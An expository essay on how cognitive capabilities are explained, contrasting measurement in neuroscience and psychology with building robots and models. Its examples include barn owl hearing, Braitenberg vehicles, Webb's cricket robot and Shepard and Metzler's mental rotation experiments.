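# Building versus measuring: two ways to explain what minds can do

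## What are the two methods, and what would count as an explanation?

A cognitive capability is something a system can do that requires processing information, such as navigating, remembering or conversing. Animals have such capabilities, and increasingly machines do too. Researchers have two main methods for explaining one. They can measure what accompanies it in brains and behaviour, as neuroscientists and experimental psychologists usually do, or they can build something that has it, as roboticists and computational modellers do. The two groups do not always mean the same thing by an explanation, so it helps to begin with a capability simple enough to follow from start to finish.

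### Turning towards a sound

A barn owl can find a mouse in total darkness. Roger Payne's experiments established that it locates prey by sound, not by heat or smell. A sound from the owl's right reaches the right ear slightly before the left. This time gap varies with the sound's horizontal direction, and a sound from straight ahead produces no gap. (The owl judges height by a difference in loudness between its ears.) How does the owl use the time gap to turn its head toward the sound?

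A measurer would put electrodes into the owl's brain and play sounds from many directions. In the nucleus laminaris, the first place where signals from the two ears meet, a cell fires most strongly when impulses from the left and right arrive at the same time. Cells further along the pathway each respond only to sounds from one small region of space, and neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring regions. Each of these findings is a correlate, meaning a measurable feature of brain activity, behaviour or a network's internal state that varies with a capability or its use.

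An intervener changes part of a system, by damaging, stimulating or editing it, and observes what follows. Eric Knudsen inactivated the optic tectum, a structure in the owl's midbrain, and found that the bird's turning towards sounds changed. In 2006 Campenhausen and Wagner removed feathers from owls' faces. Removing the loose auricular feathers had little effect. Removing the dense reflector feathers around the edge of the face badly reduced the range and directionality of the owls' hearing, and removing the rest of the head's feathers made hardly any further difference. The experiment showed which feathers matter for hearing, something observers could hardly have learned by watching an intact owl.

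The other method, synthesis, is to build a working mechanism, physical or simulated, that is supposed to have the capability under study. In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress described a hypothetical nerve network for locating sounds. Fibres from the two ears run past a row of cells from opposite ends, and a cell fires only when impulses from both ears reach it at the same moment. If the sound comes from the right, the right ear's impulse enters the row first and travels further along it before meeting the left ear's. The position of the cell that fires therefore gives the direction. Someone could build this with two microphones, some delay circuits and a motor, without using an owl, and test whether the device turns to face a handclap.

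All three are looking for a mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition that philosophers have widely adopted: a mechanism consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for the phenomenon. On this definition, a correlation is not a mechanism, although mechanisms explain many correlations. A formula that gives the right output for every input but doesn't describe what happens in between is not a mechanism either. It explains how a thing works no better than saying that a powder causes hallucinations because it has a hallucinogenic power.

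Descriptions are still useful. In *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience*, Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues (2020) distinguish descriptive models, which answer "what", from mechanistic models, which answer "how", and normative models, which answer "why". The theory that cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, are "place cells" supports a descriptive model, which specifies where in its surroundings an animal must be for a given cell to fire. The model summarizes many recordings in a rule but does not explain how the cell comes to follow it.

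Deciding which parts belong to a mechanism is difficult. The philosopher Carl Craver proposed that something counts as a component if it lies inside the system, if changing it changes the capability, and if activating the capability changes it. Experiments like Knudsen's can test the second condition, and recording from cells while sounds play can test the third, so Craver's test requires both intervening and measuring. Critics point out that an owl's cells firing is part of what it is for the owl to locate a sound, so nobody can alter the whole while leaving the parts alone. Many philosophers now regard Craver's test as describing the evidence that something is a component, and look elsewhere for what makes it one.

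### Marr's three levels

Even a known mechanism can be described in several ways. David Marr, who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, separated these into levels. *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, gives his example of a cash register. The top level, called computational, is the problem the machine solves. Here the problem is addition, which has rules such as that adding zero changes nothing and that the order of the numbers makes no difference. The algorithmic level is the procedure: add the least significant digits first, and carry if the sum exceeds 9. The implementation level is the physical parts, such as wires and transistors.

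The owl's problem is to work out a sound's direction from the gap between its arrival times at the two ears. Jeffress's row of cells is one procedure for doing this. Another would start a count when the sound reaches one ear and stop it when the sound reaches the other. Either procedure could run on nerve cells or on a circuit board.

The number of levels need not be three. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had four, with one for choosing the particular mechanisms that carry out the procedure and another for realising those mechanisms in hardware. A more recent complaint is that the bottom level groups together things that should be kept apart. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, divides it into a system's intrinsic causal structure, the functions of a living organism, and the organism's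 coupling with its environment. These finer divisions matter little for the owl, but they matter a good deal to anyone who suspects that a mind depends on what it is made of, or on being alive.

Some levels are also easier to study than others, and which ones are easier depends on the system. For AI, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends starting at the top and reasoning from the training objective, which engineers understand well, towards behaviour they understand less well. Researchers studying an owl have no known training objective to start from. It is also unsettled how far down an explanation has to reach. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls the question of how much a good explanation of cognition must agree with what is known about brains "highly disputed territory".

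### One capability, many mechanisms

Much of that dispute goes back to multiple realisability, the possibility that quite different mechanisms produce the same capability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts, Hilary Putnam introduced the idea to the philosophy of mind in 1967, using pain as his example. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem able to feel pain, but their nervous systems differ so much that they are unlikely to share a single physical state that accounts for it. Mousetraps are a simpler example, since different mechanisms can catch mice. Owls are another, because the uneven ears that let them judge the height of a sound's source have evolved at least three times. The barn owl's ear flaps sit at different heights, the saw-whet owl's skull is lopsided, and the long-eared owl's ears are made uneven by a membrane of skin.

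David Lewis replied to Putnam that we can still identify pain with a physical state, provided we make the claim about one kind of creature at a time. Pain could be one state in humans and another in molluscs. This reply helps the measurer, because "how does the barn owl do it?" is then a legitimate question with one answer, regardless of how saw-whet owls and robots do it.

*Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (McGrath and Russin, 2024) argues that even if the same mind could run on different hardware, it doesn't follow that students of the mind can ignore the brain. The paper uses the example of chess, which people can play with carved pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer. A student of strategy rightly ignores these differences because they already know the rules. Someone who had to work out the rules by watching would benefit from noticing that the eight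 pieces in the front row have the same size and shape, since that suggests they move alike. Cognitive scientists are like this second person, because they are still working out the rules. I think the argument refutes the claim that brain data are irrelevant in principle, but it doesn't show how informative they are in a given case.

Two systems that do the same thing may be alike in a shallow or a deep way. They are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also get there by the same steps. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, takes an illustration from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. One hypothesis is that it computes

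(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n.

For inputs from 1 to 5, one of the brackets is zero, so the output is n. For 6, the product is 120, and 120 + 6 = 126. The hypothesis also correctly predicts 727 for 7. But the programmer reveals that the machine's last step is to add (2n − n), not n. No input can expose the difference, because 2n − n equals n, but the hypothesis is still wrong about how the machine works, since it leaves out a doubling and a subtraction. There are indefinitely many such detours, so indefinitely many procedures can produce any capability that one can. This is called underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits several different mechanisms. A match in behaviour therefore does not by itself establish a match in workings.

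Philosophers of mechanism draw the same distinction between how-possibly explanations, which describe how something could be done, and how-actually explanations, which describe how a given system does it. Jeffress's network was a how-possibly explanation in 1948. Later anatomy and physiology supported its basic premises, but it fits birds better than mammals, and researchers still argue over whether the discrepancies in mammals refute its core. The same network can therefore be close to a how-actually explanation for the barn owl but remain doubtful for the cat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favors the term "how-actually-enough" because the accuracy a model needs depends on its use.

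### When evidence constrains an explanation

Evidence constrains an explanation to the degree that it rules out rival explanations. The law of likelihood is a fairly exact version of this idea, according to which a result supports explanation A over explanation B if and only if the result is more probable supposing A than supposing B. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the support is.

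Take the owl again, with Jeffress's row of cells as A and the stopwatch as B, and suppose that before any evidence comes in they are equally credible. The numbers here are invented. The first result is that owls turn accurately towards sounds. A good row of cells would probably yield that, so give it a probability of 0.9 under A; a good stopwatch would probably yield it too, say 0.8. With equal starting odds, the probability of A after the result is

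0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

The result fits A very well and has moved it from 50% to about 53%. Now an electrode finds cells that each respond best to one particular time gap. That is what A leads one to expect (0.9), and it would be a surprise under B (0.1). Taken alone, from the same equal start, this result gives

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.90.

A predicted both results equally well, so the difference comes entirely from what B predicted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* explains that the absolute size of the probabilities is irrelevant. Probabilities of 0.009 and 0.001 would also have left A at 90%. Buller similarly treats data as relevant to a choice between theories only if the data discriminate between them.

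Saul Sternberg used response times alone to study the steps people take when they search their memory. He showed people a short list of digits, then a single digit, and asked whether it had been on the list. They might scan the remembered list and stop at a match, or always scan to the end, and their answers would be the same either way. The textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* explains how response times can distinguish the two. A scan that stops at a match covers on average only half the list when the digit is there, so each extra item should slow a "yes" half as much as it slows a "no". Sternberg found that extra items slowed both equally, which favours scanning to the end.

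The classical school of statistics, founded on the work of Fisher and of Neyman and Pearson, rejects the law of likelihood. Ian Hacking, who had stated the law in 1965, had come to doubt by 1972 that a given likelihood ratio means the same strength of evidence in different applications. Vieland (2016), in *Measurement of Statistical Evidence*, agrees that this is a real flaw but thinks it can be fixed. Hacking's doubt doesn't affect comparisons of rival hypotheses on the same result, and the owl example makes only that kind of comparison.

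Two other limits bear more directly on minds. The first is that a vague theory, such as "the owl uses timing somehow," assigns no definite probability to anything an electrode might find, and many theories in psychology are this vague. The second is that the arithmetic covers only the candidates somebody has thought of. If a builder produces a third design, C, which starts out as credible as the others and also predicts the electrode's finding at 0.9, the probability of A falls from 90% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.9), or about 47%, although nobody has learned anything new about owls.

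### Why each method needs the other

The likelihood account does not favour measuring or building as such, and in practice neither method gets far alone. A builder who had not heard of Payne's experiments might build an owl that finds prey very well by sensing its heat rather than by hearing it. Measurers cannot record everything, and Levenstein and colleagues note that the choice of what to measure, and how, rests on theoretical assumptions whether or not anyone states them. They also note that writing a theory as a mathematical or computational model exposes hidden assumptions. A model can also remove the vagueness just described, because it has to give definite outputs.

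The explanation of colour vision developed this way. Thomas Young proposed in 1801 that colour vision rests on three primary colours. Hermann von Helmholtz turned the proposal into a theory of three kinds of nerve fibre, but admitted in 1868 that it had no anatomical basis. In the twentieth century physiologists, who knew from the theory what to look for, measured the light-sensitive pigments in the eye's cone cells and found the three kinds. Their measurements turned the theory from a successful guess about function into an account of actual parts.

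Even the use of Sternberg's reaction times as evidence may depend on facts about the brain. Buller argues that such timings can support one procedure over another only if each type of computational step corresponds to a type of brain state. If the same step could be a different sort of physical event on every occasion, we would have no reason to expect it to take a consistent amount of time. Buller concludes that mental procedures and the brain have to be studied together.

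The remaining disagreement is over which method rules out more possible explanations. Builders' strongest argument is that a working machine shows that a certain kind of mechanism is enough to produce the capability, which no list of correlates can show. Building also requires them to spell out every step, so a machine based on an incomplete explanation will fail. Some builders go further and hold that nobody understands what they cannot build.

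The measurer answers that the question was how this particular owl or person does it. Many mechanisms could produce the same ability, so building a machine that works only adds a candidate. We have to measure the owl or person to rule candidates out and identify the actual mechanism.

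## Why would building a mechanism explain it?

One early argument for building was that a single working machine, known as an existence proof, is enough to refute the claim that only living things can explore or adapt. In 1948, the brain physiologist W. Grey Walter built one famous example, an electronic "tortoise", and the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built another, which he called the homeostat.

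### Walter's tortoise and Ashby's homeostat

*Working Models and the Synthetic Method* (Asaro, 2006) describes how the two machines worked. The tortoise ran on three wheels. One motor drove the front wheel and another steered it continuously, so the robot wandered in loops. A photocell above the front wheel always faced the same way as the wheel. Bright light on the photocell stopped the steering motor but not the drive motor, so the tortoise went straight towards the light. If it bumped into something, its shell closed a switch and the drive motor reversed.

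These two responses produced a variety of behaviour, some of which Walter had not planned. He had fitted a small lamp to the tortoise to indicate when the steering motor was running. When the tortoise faced a mirror, the reflected lamplight stopped the motor, which put out the lamp. With the light gone, the motor started again. The tortoise jittered in front of its own image, and Walter called this self-recognition. An observer who didn't know about the lamp might have assumed that the robot contained something much more complicated than a photocell and a switch. Walter argued that complicated behaviour does not require a complicated circuit, though he did not claim that animals contain the same circuits.

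Ashby's homeostat was a stationary machine made of four units, each sending current to the other three. On top of each unit was a needle in a trough of water, and the unit counted as stable when its needle rested in the middle. If the needle strayed, charge built up until it tripped a switch, which replaced one of the unit's electrical resistances with another from a randomised set. A change in one unit disturbed the others, so the switching continued until all four were stable at once. Ashby wanted to show that random search is enough for adaptation, provided the search stops only when certain internal conditions are met. An animal might keep its temperature and blood pressure within safe limits in the same way.

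Ashby then tested the machine as if it were an animal. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry had cut and swapped the muscles in a monkey's arm so that they moved the arm in the opposite direction, and the monkey had quickly relearned how to control it. Ashby flipped a switch that reversed the current through one unit. Its needle swung the wrong way and the unit became unstable, but after a short search it settled again.

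This is only a rough match in behaviour. It shows that a random search can recover from a reversal, but it is hardly evidence that the monkey's brain recovered that way. Asaro points out that Ashby could also have used mathematics to prove anything the homeostat proved, since he had written down its equations before he built it. But the physical machine let Ashby try things that the equations had not covered. For example, he tied two of the needles together and found that the units could still reach a balance.

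Ashby's next machine shows that a builder can fail to understand his own mechanism. He hoped that the Dynamic and Multistable System, or DAMS, would be a much more sophisticated artificial brain. It was expensive and technically difficult, and when it ran, he could not make sense of the patterns in its behaviour, even though he had chosen the design himself. He gave it up after nearly seven years.

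### Two sensors and two wheels

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg avoided this trouble by keeping his machines simple and imaginary. His book *Vehicles* (1984) starts with one sensor connected to one motor and adds a few parts at a time. Shalizi explains in a review, *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*, that the plan is to continue until readers cannot resist describing the machines as having minds.

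Braitenberg's Vehicle 2 has two sensors and two motors. *From Bricks to Brains* (Dawson, Dupuis and Wilson, 2010) gives instructions for a Lego version with two light sensors at the front and a driven wheel on each side. The brighter the light on a sensor, the faster its wheel turns. Suppose a wheel's speed in centimetres per second is ten times its sensor's reading, and the wheels are 10 centimetres apart. A lamp stands ahead and to the left, so the left sensor reads 0.8 and the right reads 0.5.

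First connect each sensor to the wheel on its own side. The left wheel runs at 8 cm/s and the right wheel at 5 cm/s. The left side covers more ground, so the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp. Its rate of turn is the difference in speed divided by the distance between the wheels:

(8 − 5) / 10 = 0.3 radians per second, or about 17 degrees per second.

With the wires crossed, the left sensor's 0.8 drives the right wheel at 8 cm/s, and the right sensor's 0.5 drives the left wheel at 5 cm/s. The vehicle turns left at the same 17 degrees per second, towards the lamp.

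As the uncrossed vehicle turns away, less light reaches its sensors, so it slows down until it is creeping about in the dark. Braitenberg called this fear. The crossed vehicle gets more light as it approaches, so it speeds up. If it turns too far and the lamp ends up on its right, the right sensor gets more light than the left, which speeds up the left wheel and turns the vehicle back toward the lamp. It hits the lamp at full speed, and Braitenberg called this aggression. Neither vehicle has any part that stores a goal or represents a lamp, and they differ only in which wheel each sensor is connected to.

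Dawson and colleagues show a tangled line drawn by a pen attached to their robot. The robot was simple, and it drew the line by following a light that moved in a complicated way. An analyst who saw only the line could reproduce it by writing a program that lists every turn, then correcting the program until its drawing matched. The program would be long, and it would place all the complexity inside the robot rather than in the light's movement.

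Braitenberg argued that it is easier to invent a machine that does something than to work out from the outside how an existing machine does it, and that people who analyse a mechanism tend to overestimate its complexity. He called this the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". He explained that an analyst has to reason backwards from behaviour, searching among many possible causes, whereas an inventor knows the parts and can reason forwards to what they will do.

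Marom, Meir and colleagues (2009), in *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering*, tested whether measurements could reveal how a vehicle worked when they already knew the answer. Two ultrasonic "eyes" on a Lego robot stimulated a cultured network of living brain cells, each at a different site. A program used the order in which eight of the cells first fired to determine which side the nearest obstacle was on, then steered away. The robot avoided obstacles for 1,500 seconds. The researchers then imagined a physiologist who guesses that the information lies in how many cells fire from moment to moment, regardless of which cells. They trained a classifier on those totals, and it identified the correct eye about 90% of the time. The guess was wrong, because the steering program never used the totals, but many physiologists would take the classifier's accuracy as good support for it.

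An intervention could have exposed the mistake. Changing the order of firing but keeping the totals would have disrupted the steering, while changing the totals but keeping the order would not. So the experiment is stronger evidence that analysis is hard for someone who only records than for someone who can also intervene. A later test of neuroscience's methods on a microprocessor also exposed the weakness of only recording.

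The two tasks in Braitenberg's law also have different standards of success. The inventor may use any mechanism that works, but the analyst has to find the one that the animal uses. This difference is much of the reason invention is easier than analysis, so the ease of inventing a mechanism is no reason to think that evolution arrived at the same one. Shalizi concludes only that nature's way *may* not be hopelessly complicated. Marom and colleagues doubt even the preference for simple explanations, because they see no general reason why simple solutions should be better in biology.

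Invention is not always easy either. One of Dawson's students built two of these vehicles and put a light on the back of one, hoping that the other would follow it in a convoy. She tried brighter and brighter lights, but the other robot never followed. The robots did interact in complicated ways, which she noticed only when someone else pointed them out. Dawson and colleagues conclude that builders should watch for surprises rather than pursue a fixed design. That is good advice for exploring what simple machines can do, but a builder who wants to explain how geese fly in formation has to produce a formation, and the student's robots failed to do that.

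### Newell's complaint about experiments

Psychologists had plenty of measurements of real people, but Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, doubted that these were leading to a theory. His paper *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (Newell, 1973) began as a commentary on a symposium of experimental work that he admired. It listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had discovered and were investigating, and 24 either-or questions that they hoped to settle, such as nature or nurture, and serial or parallel processing. Another of the 24 was the question behind Sternberg's experiments with digits, whether people search their memory to the end or stop at a match.

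The title refers to the guessing game in which each yes-or-no answer narrows the possibilities. Newell thought psychology didn't progress this way, because its questions never got settled. For instance, people who hear different items in each ear find it easier to report one ear's items and then the other's than to report them in pairs. Donald Broadbent's explanation was that switching attention between ears takes time. Hundreds of papers later, while Newell was preparing his comments, *Science* published another explanation, based on how fast memories fade, and Newell was confident that it wouldn't settle the matter either.

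He blamed this partly on people doing the same task in different ways, depending on their goals and on small details of the experiment. An experimenter who averages over these different methods may find a pattern that fits no individual. Suppose three people learn a fact suddenly, one on the second attempt, one on the fourth and one on the sixth. Their average scores over the six attempts are 0, 33, 33, 67, 67 and 100%, which makes the learning look gradual.

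Newell also faulted theories for leaving out what programmers call the control structure, which determines which operation happens next. A diagram might show a memory store and a comparison process without specifying when the comparison starts or what ends it. Anyone can then make up those details to explain a result that contradicts the theory. A program has to specify them in order to keep running.

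William Chase and Herbert Simon had found that skilled chess players perceive positions differently from weaker ones, and had a theory explaining why. Newell replied that a correlation between perception and skill does not explain why masters play better. Perhaps a master associates particular moves with each familiar pattern. To find out whether that would be enough to account for a master's skill, someone would have to write a program that worked this way and see how well it played.

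Newell suggested three remedies. Psychologists could build complete models that carry out the experimental task. They could study one complicated task in depth, as Donald Dansereau had begun to do with mental multiplication. Dansereau simulated people working out problems such as 17 × 638 in their heads, and took the time for each step from separate small experiments instead of adjusting it to make the simulation fit. Or they could build a single program that performs many different tasks. According to Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), Newell spent much of his later career on this last plan. It led to Soar, a general problem-solving system that he presented as a unified theory of cognition and worked on until his death in 1992.

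Newell based this on his own reading of the field, not on a count of how many questions psychologists had settled. He still wanted them to measure as much as before, and hoped the list of phenomena would double in ten years. He also accepted that different programs could perform the same task, so even a complete model would be only one candidate. But each program would take a definite amount of time and memory, which experimenters could check. His argument for building is therefore strongest against theories too vague to predict anything, and it doesn't justify stopping once a program runs.

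### Learning from a copy that sounds wrong

A copy that fails can also be useful. The neuroscientist Romain Brette, in *What is computational neuroscience?*, compares modelling the brain with a method for finding out what gives a sound its character. Researchers first analyse a recording, perhaps of someone striking a wooden plate, and pick out features that seem important, such as the sound's frequencies and how quickly it dies away. Then they generate a new sound with only those features. If it doesn't sound like wood, they have missed something and go back to the recording to look for it.

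Brette contrasts making a sound from scratch with removing one feature from a real sound. A piano note without its first instant no longer sounds like a piano, so that instant must matter. Similarly, damaging part of a brain can show that the part is necessary for some ability. Neither experiment explains how the missing piece contributes. Making the sound from scratch tests whether a whole set of features is sufficient to produce it.

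The comparison also bears on how much detail a model needs. A perfect recording reproduces the piano exactly but doesn't explain what makes a piano sound like a piano. Brette thinks a simulation containing every measured component of a brain could explain just as little. He says the main thing to explain about the barn owl is how it catches a mouse in the dark. He values a model that does this with a few well-chosen parts over one that reproduces all the electrode recordings but can't catch the mouse.

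However, one problem with judging success by the result is that different mechanisms can produce the same result. A loudspeaker can sound like a piano without having any strings. Synthesizing a note was still a good method because the question was which features a *listener* needs. In the owl's case, though, a robot that catches mice would pass Brette's test even if it used the stopwatch instead of Jeffress's row of cells. Failures are also ambiguous, since a dull note may mean that the researchers chose the wrong features, or only that they programmed the right ones badly. The method works well in acoustics partly because researchers can quickly change one feature and listen again.

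### A robot that follows cricket song

The biologist and roboticist Barbara Webb put building to a harder test by modelling a real animal, the cricket, on which experimenters had already collected a lot of data. In *What does robotics offer animal behavior* (2000), Webb asked whether such robots deepen biologists' understanding or are just an attention-grabbing gimmick. The cricket robot is a good case for answering that question.

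A female cricket finds a mate by walking towards a male's song. The song is a pure tone of 4 to 5 kilohertz, broken into bursts called syllables, each lasting 10 to 30 milliseconds. She has an ear on each foreleg and can compare the sound at each. If experimenters change the tone or the spacing of the syllables, she tracks the song less well. She can also pick out one male when several are singing. Researchers usually inferred that she has two mechanisms working side by side, one for locating a song and one for recognising whether it is the right song.

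Webb hypothesized that a female cricket needs only to turn towards the side that responds first. The early robot was a wheeled Lego machine with specially made circuits for hearing. According to the project's web page, *Phonotaxis in crickets and robots*, the builders later fitted a hearing circuit to a small commercial robot, the Khepera, to play it real cricket songs and repeat experiments done on crickets.

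*A simple latency-dependent spiking-neuron model of cricket phonotaxis* (Webb and Scutt, 2000) describes a version with just four simulated neurons. Each side has an auditory neuron, which receives sound from that side's ear, and a motor neuron, which turns the robot to that side. Each auditory neuron excites the motor neuron on its own side and inhibits the one on the other side. Sound is stronger at the ear nearer the singer, so the auditory neuron on that side fires sooner. The motor neuron responds only after the auditory neuron on its side has fired ahead of the other several times.

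That requirement is what makes the circuit selective. An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that each syllable adds 1 unit of charge to the motor neuron, that half the charge leaks away every 40 milliseconds, and that the neuron fires when it reaches 1.8. If syllables arrive every 40 milliseconds, the charge after each one is

1, then 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875,

and the neuron fires on the fourth. If they arrive every 80 milliseconds, three quarters of the charge leaks away in between. The charge goes 1, 1.25, 1.31 and so on, never exceeds 1.34, and the robot never turns. Syllables that come too close together fail for another reason, because the auditory neurons have no time to recover and mark the start of each new one. The circuit thus responds to songs with a suitable rhythm, although no part of it has the separate job of checking the rhythm.

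The robot found the song, but tracked it less well when the experimenters changed the spacing of the syllables. It wandered when they played a song from directly above, behavior that researchers had taken as a sign of song analysis in real crickets. When several speakers played similar songs at once, it went to one of them. Webb and Scutt found that it behaved much like a cricket in all their tests except one, in which they split a song between sources. Some of its simulated neurons resembled the "recognition neurons" that physiologists had reported in crickets. A physiologist recording from the robot could have found a cell that fired only for the right song and wrongly concluded that the robot had a separate recognition stage.

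Before the robot was built, the preference that female crickets showed for a particular rhythm in experiments seemed to favour a separate recogniser, because it was hard to see how they could manage without one. The robot showed that the same preference was likely even without a separate recogniser, so the preference became only weak evidence that crickets have one.

But the robot did not show that crickets lack a recogniser, and its failure with the split song is some evidence that they work differently from it. *Spiking neuron network simulation* describes a later model from the same research, which adds two layers of "brain" neurons that filter the song's rhythm before any turn, and calls the four-neuron version simpler but less realistic. The builders based the extra layers on cells that a physiologist had described in real crickets in 1984. Those cells alone don't establish that crickets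 have a separate recognition stage, since the four-neuron robot had shown that a cell can look like a recogniser without being part of one.

Interventions on crickets narrow the possible mechanisms a little. Webb and Reeve report in *Robot models of cricket auditory behaviour* that destroying or silencing AN1, a neuron that carries signals from the ear's pathway to the brain, strongly affects song-following. A neighbouring neuron, AN2, seems to be critical for escaping from bats. Modellers can use this result to decide which neuron to include, but it doesn't distinguish between the two hypotheses, because a cricket would need something like AN1 with or without a recogniser. A more useful experiment would be to silence only the cells that filter rhythm and see whether the female then walked towards the wrong songs.

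### Does replication prove understanding?

Webb and Scutt concluded only that the evidence for a separate recogniser was not good enough to rule out a simpler mechanism. Some philosophers have made much stronger claims for building. In 1995 Daniel Dennett described cognitive science as reverse engineering, in which you "prove, through building, that you have figured out how the human mechanism works". Marcin Miłkowski wrote in 2013 that replicating a mechanism in a different medium is the only way to be sure that you understand it and have its complete causal model.

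The idea that we come to know things by making them goes back at least to Giambattista Vico in the early eighteenth century. As Dawson and colleagues recount, Vico held that people can truly know only what they have made. He concluded that they should study law and society, which are human creations, and that only God could know nature. Today's builders hope to overcome this limit by making a piece of nature themselves.

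Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij (2025), in *Modern Alchemy*, think that the whole approach is a mistake. They call it makeism, a term from earlier work by van Rooij and others. A makeist starts from the view that thinking is a kind of computation and takes it to imply one or more of the following:

- people can make cognition, or remake it, in a computer;
- making it means that they can explain or understand it;
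- they cannot explain or understand it unless they can make it.

One can accept any one of these and reject the others. Ashby's DAMS is a counterexample to the idea that making something is enough to understand it, at least if making only means assembling a machine that runs. Dennett could reply that DAMS was not a replica of anything. That helps him only if someone can tell a replica from a machine that merely behaves similarly, which requires knowing how the original works.

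The claim that understanding requires making has a different problem, which is that people can understand things they can't make. Astronomers understand fairly well why the Sun shines, but they can't make a sun. Guest and colleagues add that, given a theorem that human-like AI cannot feasibly be learned from data, anyone who holds this view would have to conclude that nobody will ever understand the mind. Miłkowski's version is more careful, since he writes of making *sure* that one understands. Building is a good check on an explanation, but it isn't the only one, since nobody had to build an eye to confirm Helmholtz's theory of colour vision.

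### Porcelain and the System/360

*Modern Alchemy* mainly argues that reverse engineering covers two activities with incompatible rules. Its example of copying a substance is porcelain, which Chinese potters had made for centuries. Europeans bought it in huge quantities and tried to imitate it with glass, soapstone and animal bones. Florentine makers produced a soft version in about 1575. In 1708 the alchemist Johann Böttger made true hard porcelain in Saxony, and a few years later a Jesuit missionary sent home detailed letters on how the Chinese made it. In 1794 Josiah Spode developed bone china in England, using ash from cattle bones.

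So there was more than one recipe, though Guest and colleagues stress that there were very few. A potter checks a candidate by comparing it with the original, for example in how white it is and how much light it lets through. Each further match gives the potter more reason to think the two are the same material. A near miss also helps, because a small change to the ingredients or the firing may bring the copy closer.

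Copying a computer is different, because a copy succeeds if it runs every program that the original runs and gives the same output for the same input. There is no limit to the number of internal designs that can achieve this. IBM announced its System/360 computers in 1964, and their success led other manufacturers to want machines that could run the same programs. The American company RCA advertised one that accepted the same instructions but was "quite different" inside. The Soviet Union and its allies began their own series in 1967 and had the first machine by 1971, with the help of espionage as well as legal licences. One model, the ES-1040, combined features that no single IBM model had, but this didn't matter as long as it ran the same programs correctly.

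Matching measurements is a poor test of success here. Two identical laptops may show completely different pictures because their owners are doing different things. A laptop and a tiny single-board computer may show the same film, although their hardware has little in common. Guest and colleagues accuse many neuroscientists of ignoring this. These neuroscientists describe the mind as a computer, which ought to make them expect endless possible designs, but they judge their models by how closely these correlate with brain data, as if they were checking porcelain. Guest and colleagues add that both kinds of copying relied on obtaining the makers' secrets, which is impossible for the brain because nobody designed it.

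The charge is fair against anyone who argues that a network must work like a brain because its activity correlates with the brain's, but it goes too far as an argument against looking for internal similarity at all. A machine that gives the same outputs as IBM's is weakly equivalent to it, which is enough to run IBM's software. Finding out how IBM's machine worked requires strong equivalence, which can't be established without looking inside. A person can believe that a mind might run on endlessly many designs and still want to find out which one humans have.

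Porcelain itself supports this reply. Bone china is whiter and more translucent than other porcelain, but its recipe doesn't explain how Chinese potters made theirs, because they didn't use cattle bones. So a good copy can come from the wrong recipe even when the thing being copied is a substance. The same problem is much worse in the computer case.

Guest and colleagues accept a more modest, ordinary kind of modelling, in which researchers analyse a capability, state a theory of it and build a model of that theory. They also quote with approval a remark by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski and his co-authors that a working model can suggest hypotheses and rule some out, but can't prove that the brain solves the problem in the same way. That limited role is enough for Walter's tortoise, which had only to show that a simple circuit *could* produce varied behaviour. For that purpose, it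 doesn't matter how many other circuits could do the same.

Webb's robot was useful because it produced the behaviour with a second design, at a time when most researchers had been considering only one. Brette's method is more vulnerable to the existence of many possible designs, because a copy that performs well may have the wrong parts. Guest and colleagues also warn that when a cloned computer fails to run a program, the engineers may not be able to tell from the failure what to fix. A modeller can reduce that problem by changing one part at a time, which is easier with four neurons than with a mainframe.

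Newell is the hardest to classify. His idea of a single program for the whole mind sounds like makeism, and he thought psychology needed complete working models to become unified. But he never treated a running program as proof that people think the same way. He wanted experimenters to compare the program's timing and memory use with people's, across enough different tasks that few rival programs could match the human results on all of them.

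## What can measurement alone establish?

Newell wanted to use timings to check finished programs. Timings can also rule out explanations before anyone has written a program. One of the best examples is an experiment on how people recognise a shape from a new angle.

### Turning shapes in the mind

Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, gave eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings to compare. Each drawing showed an unfamiliar object made of ten cubes, joined face to face into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half the pairs, both drawings showed the same object, at orientations that differed by 0 to 180 degrees. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, so no rotation would make them match. People pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different" as quickly as they could without making mistakes, and 96.8% of their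 answers were correct.

For the matching pairs, response time rose linearly with the angle between the two objects, from about 1 second at 0 degrees to between 4 and 6 seconds, depending on the person, at 180 degrees. Shepard and Metzler put the average speed at roughly 60 degrees per second, though anyone who took 6 seconds at 180 degrees must have been rotating the object at closer to 36. All eight people said they had imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other.

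The experiment made several other explanations less likely. People were slower at 180 degrees than at 0, which would not be expected if they were comparing descriptions that stay the same from any angle, such as the number of cubes between one bend and the next. Shepard and Metzler used mirror images for the non-matching pairs so that people could not rely on finding a feature that only one of the objects had. In half of the matching pairs, the drawings differed only by a flat turn, like a photograph turned on a desk. In the other half, the object had turned in depth, which changes the drawing's outline. People were just as fast with these pairs, although turning the drawings as flat pictures would have worked only for the first half.

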